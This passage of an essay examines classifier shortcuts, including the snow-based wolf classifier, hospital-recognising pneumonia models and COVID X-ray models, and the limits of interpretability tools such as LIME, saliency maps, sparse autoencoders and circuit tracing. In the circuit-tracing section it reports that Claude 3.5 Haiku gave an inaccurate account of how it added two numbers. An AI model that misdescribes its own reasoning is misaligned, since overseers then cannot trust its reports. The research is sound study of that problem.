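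The third network was built to predict from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. Given five pictures of each person, it picked the gay member of a pair 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But many of the features it used came from grooming and posing, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that this network does not help us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

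She mentions the snow and tank classifiers only briefly, as models that use stand-ins instead of what makes the difference, but they support her argument well. Anyone can completely understand the rule "dark means tank", but nobody learns anything about tanks from it, because darkness and tanks are connected only in the photographs.

### Whether the link can be checked without knowing the model

The three networks are good evidence that the link matters, but they do not show that opacity is harmless, because all three are about equally opaque. Showing that would require comparing models that have equally good links but differ in how well people understand them.

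The wolf case also shows that it is unclear what the evidence has to link. Zoologists know how wolves and huskies differ in appearance, much as doctors know what a cancerous mole looks like. If such knowledge were enough, link uncertainty would be low for any classifier trained on photographs of wolves, including one that uses snow. The evidence must therefore connect wolves to the feature the classifier actually uses, and nobody can look for that evidence without knowing what the feature is. Sullivan agrees that people need some high-level knowledge of how a network works, but she thinks maps of the image regions that most influenced an answer can supply enough of it. There is a separate dispute about how far to trust such maps.

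Her analogy between a network and a routine for calculating factorials has a similar weakness. A climate scientist whose program needs $7! = 5040$ does not have to know how the computer multiplies the numbers, because mathematicians have defined the factorial independently of any program. Nobody has a comparable definition of the function a network has learned from photographs, and that function could be the snow rule or the shape rule.

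Boge, who described the Actually Smart Hans problem, distinguishes opacity in how a network learns and calculates from opacity in what it has learned about the world. Researchers can study the two separately. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network held about the input and the label as training went on. Their inputs were patterns of dots that could have stood for anything, so the results were about how the network learned. In the particle experiment described earlier, physicists found out what a network had been using without having to follow its training.

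The snow classifier's calculation is fairly transparent, since its last stage is a logistic regression. But none of its weights is labelled "snow", and many of the students didn't identify snow as a factor until they saw the highlighted patches. Sullivan argues convincingly that people can do without the details of the calculation. Her argument is much weaker for what the network has learned, because nobody can assess the link between the model and the phenomenon without knowing that.

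### What counts as understanding

Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Networks plainly provide understanding if all that requires is that scientists use them to find out something about the world. He applies a stricter standard, under which a person who understands why something happens must have an explanation that is largely correct and free of irrelevant information. The person must also accept the explanation, have good reason to do so, and be able to draw inferences from it.

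Weather forecasting shows how demanding the stricter standard is. Researchers trained an ensemble of 32 networks on past weather, using almost no meteorology, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. Someone who learns from such a network that a storm is coming does not learn why. Beisbart argues that the network would have to contain an explanation to meet the standard, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. They can still use its forecasts as evidence in a wider investigation that ends in an explanation.

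On the weaker standard, Sullivan's claim that opacity does not prevent understanding is easy to accept, but it is also a more modest claim. She writes, for example, that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. This explains how forecasting can work but does not explain how schizophrenia develops.

The snow classifier fails the stricter standard because standing on snow does not explain why an animal is a wolf. A perfect classifier that used the muzzle would fail too. A long muzzle helps zoologists recognise wolves, but an animal is a wolf because of its ancestry. Sullivan concedes that a simple sorting task may have no explanatory question to answer. For such tasks, the complaint that a model gives prediction without understanding is weak, and the reliabilist's question about errors is the important one.

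### Tasks that need knowledge people can follow

Boon responds to the journalist Chris Anderson, who claimed in 2008 that with enough data, scientists would no longer need theories. She grants that machines can do a good deal of intellectual work, such as matching fingerprints, assigning images to categories that people have defined, finding patterns in large collections of data, and running calculations faster than any expert. But she argues that people need knowledge they can comprehend to ask questions, work out what kind of problem they face, design interventions, and notice that one problem resembles another.

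One of her examples is Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, $F = kx$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. If Robert Hooke had given his measurements to a learning machine, it could have predicted how far his springs would stretch, and nobody would have needed the concept of stiffness. But that concept also lets an engineer predict how springs will behave in combination. If springs with stiffnesses of 50 and 100 newtons per metre are fixed side by side, so that they stretch together under a load of 10 newtons, the engineer can add the stiffnesses to get 150 and calculate, before building anything, that the springs will stretch by $10/150$ of a metre, or about 7 centimetres. A network trained on single springs would predict 20 and 10 centimetres for the two springs separately, and those predictions alone are not enough to work out how the springs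 will share the load.

By this standard, the snow classifier adequately performs a task that machines can do, sorting pictures into two categories, when the background matches the animal. It doesn't help someone decide which photographs to take next or predict whether the system will work in July. People can answer those questions once they know that the classifier uses snow, because they already know that snow melts and that huskies pull sleds.

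Boon's argument does not show that every model must use comprehensible features. A network could do the sorting while people keep their theories for the other tasks. The danger is that people cannot apply their theories to a network without knowing what it relies on.

### Whether a network represents what it predicts

A related debate is whether a trained network represents anything in the world, as a map represents a city. Boge doubted this because the inner parts of a network have no clear meaning. In 2023 Sullivan replied that highly simplified scientific models also differ greatly from their subjects and still represent them. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks her reply overlooks how scientists use simplified models. They decide which part of the model stands for which part of the world, and then reason with those parts.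 In Schelling's model, a coin stands for a person and an empty square for a vacant house. Users of a network normally draw a conclusion from its output without making any such assignment.

Some philosophers say a model represents something whenever people can properly draw conclusions about that thing from the model. Networks might meet this condition, but Kieval worries that "representation" then means very little. He proposes a middle course, in which scientists build what they know about the subject into the network's architecture. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers made it respect the triangle inequality, so the estimated distance between two parts of a protein should not exceed the length of a detour through a third part. He argues that such constraints don't prove the network has learned real structure, but they give scientists more reason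 to think so than they would have with a standard network applied without that knowledge.

How much reason a constraint gives people to trust a model depends on which rules it excludes. The triangle inequality excludes shapes that cannot exist, but a model that obeys it can still predict a possible shape in many wrong ways. In the wolf case, a convolutional network builds in the reasonable assumption that a wolf is a wolf wherever it appears in the picture. The same assumption holds for snow, so it would not have stopped a network from learning to identify wolves by the snow. Limiting the classifier to the animal's head would have excluded the snow, but someone would have had to know that the head matters.

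### Who controls the features

Scientists used to decide which features a statistical model could use. In psychiatry, for example, an expert might choose the thickness of the brain's cortex, measure it on each scan and give the numbers to the model. Many neural networks now construct their own features from the raw scan. The philosopher Paul Humphreys concluded that such systems push people out of the centre of science, because the networks' internal representations may not match any concept people have.

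Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, and he proposes two conditions for scientists' control over a tool. The first, tracking, is met to the extent that the tool's behavior conforms to the standards of their field. The second, tracing, is met to the extent that they can follow how the tool reached its result. A shortcut is a failure of tracking. On this account, zoologists lack control over the snow classifier because its answers do not depend on anything they accept as evidence about wolves.

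Ratti also points out that people still make many of the choices that shape a network, such as defining the problem, selecting the data and deciding which errors matter most. A hospital trying to avoid missed tumours will tune its system differently from one trying to avoid unnecessary operations. He argues that these choices leave scientists at least partly in control.

Choosing the training pictures gives people control over a classifier's features only if they know what their choices do. Dietterich's student workers influenced the insect classifier's features by photographing one box at a time, just as the wolf experimenters influenced theirs by choosing the pictures. But the students had no control over the features, because they did not know that the order of the photographs mattered.

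Tools also influence scientists' goals. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how a disease works. Large networks sort tumours well but describe mechanisms poorly, so biologists who adopt them have reason to put classification first. Ratti calls this the normativity of machine learning, meaning that using the method commits a field to some goals over others. A reliabilist can say that the networks meet the goals biologists have set for them, but biologists may have chosen those goals because networks can meet them.

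## Whether we can find out which features a model uses

Much of the argument about reliability and understanding depends on whether people can find out which features a network uses. Test accuracy does not show this, and a network has too many weights to read one by one, so researchers have built other tools. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and for photographs they usually show the scores as a heat map. Other methods separate the activity inside the network into components.

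### How LIME works

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues tried on the snow classifier, is a feature attribution method that needs no access to the model's internals. To explain the classifier's answer for one photograph, it divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The fit gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and the formula is limited to a few patches.

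Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the photograph, $z$ for an altered copy, and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are on. LIME looks for the formula $g$ that gives the smallest value of

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $g$ is a weighted sum of the patches. Each copy $z$ has the weight $w(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D(x,z)$ is its distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ rules out any formula with more than a chosen number of patches.

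Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing snow, the animal's head and its body, and each grey patch halves a copy's weight. A classifier that relies on snow might give the eight possible copies these probabilities of "wolf".

| Snow | Head | Body | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.9 | 1 |
| on | on | off | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| on | off | on | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| on | off | off | 0.9 | 1/4 |
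| off | on | on | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| off | on | off | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| off | off | on | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| off | off | off | 0.1 | 1/8 |

With these weights, the best coefficient for a patch is the weighted average output with the patch on, minus the weighted average with it off. For the snow, this is $0.9 - 0.17 = 0.73$. The head gets 0.03 and the body gets 0. If the formula may use only one patch, LIME highlights the snow.

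The result depends on the colour LIME uses to hide patches. The classifier in the wolf experiment answered "wolf" for any light background at the bottom of the picture, not only for snow. If LIME had painted the patches white instead of grey, a hidden patch of snow would still have looked like a light background. All eight outputs would be 0.9, and LIME would give snow a coefficient of 0 even though the classifier uses nothing else.

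The scores also depend on how LIME divides the photograph into patches. Suppose LIME splits the snow into left and right halves, and either half is enough to produce an output of 0.9. Hiding one half usually changes nothing, because the other is still visible. Each half then gets a score of 0.24, so the snow as a whole gets 0.49 instead of 0.73, although neither the classifier nor the photograph has changed. If a patch contained both snow and the wolf's legs, a high score would not show which of them affected the output.

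Within these limits LIME can be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words the explanations should identify. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them. They also showed explanations of the newsgroup classifier to people recruited online, who knew a little about religion and nothing about machine learning. These people marked words that seemed irrelevant, such as those from message headers, and retraining without the marked words made the classifier more accurate on web pages that were not in its training data. They could do this because the features were words, and it is easy to recognize that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

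### Heat maps of scrambled networks

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output downwards, and comparing the new heat maps with the originals. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal.

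Most of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even after the researchers had scrambled every layer. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures.

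Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", whatever features the network used. Two other methods were harder to judge. One was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. After the scrambling, a viewer could still make out the bird in its maps, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones.

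Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that the test rewards noise. Two maps of random dots have nothing in common, so a method that produced random dots would get the best possible score. They also pointed out that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling.

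Binder and colleagues compared the results with a different test, which blurs the regions that a method scores highly and measures how far the output falls. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods on this test, so the two tests rank the methods in roughly opposite orders. Since noise can pass the randomisation test, passing it is weak evidence for a method. Failing it is more serious if the map stays largely unchanged after every layer is scrambled, because the network then retains nothing it learned for the map to explain.

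### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Nearly all the students in the wolf experiment mentioned snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but snow is easy to name, and the experimenters chose pictures that showed the classifier's reliance on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for.

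The experimenters used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for concepts that the user specifies in advance, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. When the experimenters knew the signal and looked at pictures containing it, heat maps and concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. When the pictures did not contain the signal, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. A heat map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture, so a user has to pick pictures that contain the signal before the map can help.

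Heat maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For plain gradient maps on dog photographs, the average was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a user could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the network used it.

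Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model themselves. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Explanations made these people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who used concept scores gave a faulty classifier a median rating as low as 2. The warning also lowered the rating of sound classifiers from 4 to 3 when people saw no explanations, so some of the caution was general suspicion of classifiers.

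*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them. Both works study shortcuts that the experimenters planted.

In one known success, researchers compared many heat maps and found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. They made a heat map for each horse picture in PASCAL VOC, a collection that researchers had used for years, then shrank the maps to a common size and used a clustering program to group similar ones. In some groups the scores lay on the horse and rider. In others they lay in a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs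 had a copyright tag from the same source.

They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the photograph "horse".

Nobody had to suspect the tag beforehand, because the clustering program needed only a group of maps with scores in the same unusual place. Someone looking at a few maps one at a time could easily have missed it. Like LIME, the method can miss features that aren't confined to one part of an image, such as a blurred background or the change in overall brightness in the tank story. The resulting maps might not form a group that anyone would notice.

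### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably show whether a model responds to a feature. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an example $x$ add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output for a set of baseline examples $\mu$:

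$$\sum_{j} \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides credit among features using a rule from game theory, are both complete and linear. LIME is not covered.

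The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

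An invented example with a single feature shows how the theorem works. Brightness runs from 0 to 100, the photograph has a brightness of 60, and the baseline photograph has a brightness of 20. The user wants to know whether changes in brightness between 50 and 70 affect the model's output, $f$. Completeness fixes the score for brightness at $f(60) - f(20)$. One model outputs 0.5 everywhere between 50 and 70 but 0.1 at 20, so brightness scores 0.4 although it makes no difference in the range. Another model's output rises from 0.2 at 50 to 0.8 at 70, passing 0.5 at 60, and is also 0.5 at 20. Brightness then scores 0, although it makes a large difference in the range.

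Suppose that a user has any rule for reading the scores. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly flagging a model that responds to the feature, and its specificity the lowest probability of correctly clearing a model that does not. Under the assumptions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule does better than guessing.

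This is a worst case over all the models in the family, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence about the wolf experiment than it might seem, because Bilodeau and colleagues scored single pixels under small random changes, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out whole patches.

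The scores can still be correct when the theorem applies. In the example, 0.4 is exactly the difference between the output for this photograph and the output for the darker one. But it is a mistake to use that difference to draw conclusions about brightness between 50 and 70.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the user's question to the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials on one feature never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with probability at least

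$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods score parts of the input, but a network may use some combination that it computes from them. Researchers who look inside networks have found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of possible activity. Only a few features are active at any time, so they seldom interfere with each other.

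A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the activity $\mathbf{x}$ of one layer and rebuilds it as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j} z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a learned direction, $z_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

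The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a direction most strongly and name the direction. In small language models, they have found directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check an autoencoder's results against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained four current autoencoder designs on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. All four reconstructed the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. A shortcut that appears in a small share of the data could easily be among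 the directions they missed.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two real language models, with some of the autoencoders' parts tied to random values. The most successful of these had to keep each direction close to a random starting point. It scored close to a normal autoencoder on how well descriptions written by a language model fitted the directions (0.87 against 0.90), how well a single direction picked out a concept such as a profession (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit might, for example, change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language spoken there as French.

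The directions described as "close to random" could still change considerably during training. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction of length 1 could still have a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6, set freely by training. When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The normal autoencoders had therefore learned something that mattered for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on the method.

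In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. One test bears directly on shortcuts. It trains a small classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, then switches off the directions most tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. A better autoencoder should score higher. Chanin found that when the test switches off 500 directions, the score falls as the autoencoder trains. He also found that with many directions switched off, the score falls as the autoencoder's features match known true features more closely. He concludes that nobody should use the test to evaluate autoencoders.

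The other tests were sounder but often too coarse. Chanin trained four slightly different autoencoders three times each, and only seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish between them. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. He also calculated that, on the test of single directions that Korznikov and colleagues used, comparing single runs cannot reliably detect a difference below 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so a near tie on this test may only reflect its lack of precision.

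### Circuit tracing and the addition case

A list of features does not show how the network gets from one to the next. Circuit tracing, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, is meant to show these steps. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activity. For a single prompt, the researchers replace the layers with transcoders, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They then suppress or strengthen features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

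Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

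When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this procedure in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever means gave correct answers. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence about which features it uses, even when it describes a correct way to do the sum.

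Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. The transcoders leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and the graphs do not show how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their results apply to them, so it is still unclear how much of a traced circuit reflects the transcoder rather than the model.

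### Why the question stays open

One obstacle is that the methods give conflicting answers, and we have no independent record of the right one. The randomisation and blurring tests support different heat maps. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If one model relies more on snow than on muzzle, and an equally good model does the reverse, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. We could still rank the features of a single finished model, but the proof is a reason not to treat that ranking as a fact about wolves.

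Another obstacle is that a feature may have no human name. Chanin allows for this in his artificial tests. The letter L, for instance, might be two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the small letter. Conversely, a model can use a single quantity that people would need a paragraph to describe. The features in the addition case are easy to describe once found, but arithmetic textbooks don't list "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Researchers often name features by having one language model write a description and another use it to predict when the feature will be active. Partly random autoencoders produced directions with names such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so a fitting name does not prove that the model itself uses that concept.

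Even a correctly named feature may have no effect on the network's answers. Suppose a classifier's last layer receives one number for snow, $a_1$, and one for muzzle length, $a_2$, and computes the score $2a_1 + 0a_2$. Someone could read the muzzle length perfectly from $a_2$, but changing $a_2$ would not change the score. Real networks can come close to this. The Waterbirds networks contained nearly all the information needed to identify the birds, but their answers still often followed the background. A test that only checks whether a concept can be read from a network's activity therefore can't show whether the network uses that concept.

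*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts most of these criticisms but still defends explanations made after training. Oh distinguishes understanding the model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and argues that an approximate explanation can be enough for understanding the phenomenon if it leads to a claim that scientists can test. This argument is close to Duede's defence of opaque models as guides to discovery, but it does not help someone deciding whether to deploy the wolf classifier, because that decision is about the model.

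### What an intervention can settle

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature alone and see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues needed to be certain which of their networks relied on the planted signals, and they did not use a heat map to establish it. They calculated what they call a spurious score. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, it is

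$$P\big(f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big),$$

the share of pictures from outside the class that the network moves into it when someone adds the signal. They counted a network as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The same test would work for wolves. If an experimenter put snow behind 100 animals that the classifier had called huskies, and it then called 90 of them wolves, the score would be 0.9. A heat map cannot establish that the classifier uses the snow, because a map can highlight a patch that the network ignores. The gradient maps of dogs, for example, highlighted the tag equally well for both kinds of network.

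An intervention still has to change one thing at a time, which is difficult. Snow also makes a picture brighter, so a classifier that relied on brightness would get a high score for snow. The experimenter would have to add dark snow or brighten the grass to separate the two. Removing a feature can also make it look unused when the classifier does rely on it. In the LIME example with the snow in two halves, hiding either half alone left the output at 0.9, even though the classifier used snow.

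Interventions inside the network also may not reveal which features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues could edit what a model said about Paris almost as well with directions tied to random starting points as with freely trained ones. The edits changed the model's answers, so the activity they altered mattered, but this did not show that the directions were the units in which the model represents cities and countries. A researcher who changes the snow in a photograph knows what snow is, but has only a label for a direction inside a network, and that label may be wrong even when the intervention works.

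## Whether models that use the wrong features fail in new conditions

We can know that a classifier relies on snow without knowing how often it will be wrong in use. Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that dataset bias is "real but exaggerated". He writes that if it were as common and serious as people claim, they could name many deployed systems it had made useless, and would not need to repeat a fiction from fifty years ago.

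### Why Branwen expects few such failures

Some of Branwen's reasons concern brightness. Developers often rescale pictures to a standard range before training and add cropped, tinted, brightened or darkened copies. These steps make overall brightness a much poorer guide to the label.

Branwen's other reasons apply to shortcuts in general. A large collection contains pictures from many people, places and cameras, and a shortcut that works for one of its thousand classes rarely works for the rest. Developers who have only a few hundred pictures usually start from a network already trained on such a collection. Heat maps should show when a tank detector is ignoring the tank. Finally, he thinks the problem tends to limit itself, because the mistakes a biased network makes in use become new examples that contradict the shortcut.

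Branwen cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros. When they applied a car classifier trained on ImageNet to the cars in PASCAL VOC, its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. The loss was large, but accuracy did not fall to near zero for any pair of collections, so the classifiers had learned something that carried over. Branwen also lists real cases of dataset bias and notes that ordinary held-out data exposed most of them. In a 2017 contest to identify fish in photographs, for example, one entrant's network did very well until it was tested on the organisers' validation pictures. In the training pictures, it could identify the type of fish from the boat.

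Dietterich's first-hand account of an insect classifier, a case similar to the tank story, supports Branwen only in part. As Branwen would expect, a heat map showed that the classifier depended on bubbles, but its good results had not revealed the problem. The mistake also happened in a laboratory, and Dietterich does not describe anyone relying on the classifier.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

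Medical imaging is a harder test of Branwen's argument because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

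The researchers trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. They tested each network on X-rays it had not been trained on and measured its AUC, which the earthquake researchers also used for their aftershock forecasts. Here, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it.

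| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at the NIH | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on its two halves. Within either hospital, it was about as good as the network trained there alone. Most of the extra score came from telling the hospitals apart. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares,

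$$\frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86,$$

and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

The network trained on pooled data fell from 0.931 at familiar hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, but 0.815 was the best score any of the three networks achieved there, so pooling did not make the network worse in Indiana. Pooling did make the test on familiar hospitals misleading, which could still harm patients if doctors trusted the higher figure.

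Another experiment shows more directly that the network was exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the combined set and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall there is uncertain, but the gap between the two tests clearly grew.

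A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for over 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, which differed between hospitals. But most regions of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital, even without the token.

Training and using a model at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the emergency department or inpatient wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

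All of these networks had first trained on ImageNet, so pretraining did not protect them as Branwen's argument would suggest.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that the developers had taken the positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, as the weather did in the tank story.

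DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a system. They combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, with the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays without the disease. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also lost performance when tested on the first set, although the Spanish X-rays came from one region and one research team had published them.

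A model can do poorly at a new hospital for reasons other than using the wrong features. The X-rays from scientific articles probably showed unusually clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap in performance remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

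They then edited the X-rays. In one pair, from a healthy patient and an infected one, they swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most four of 1,000 swaps had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

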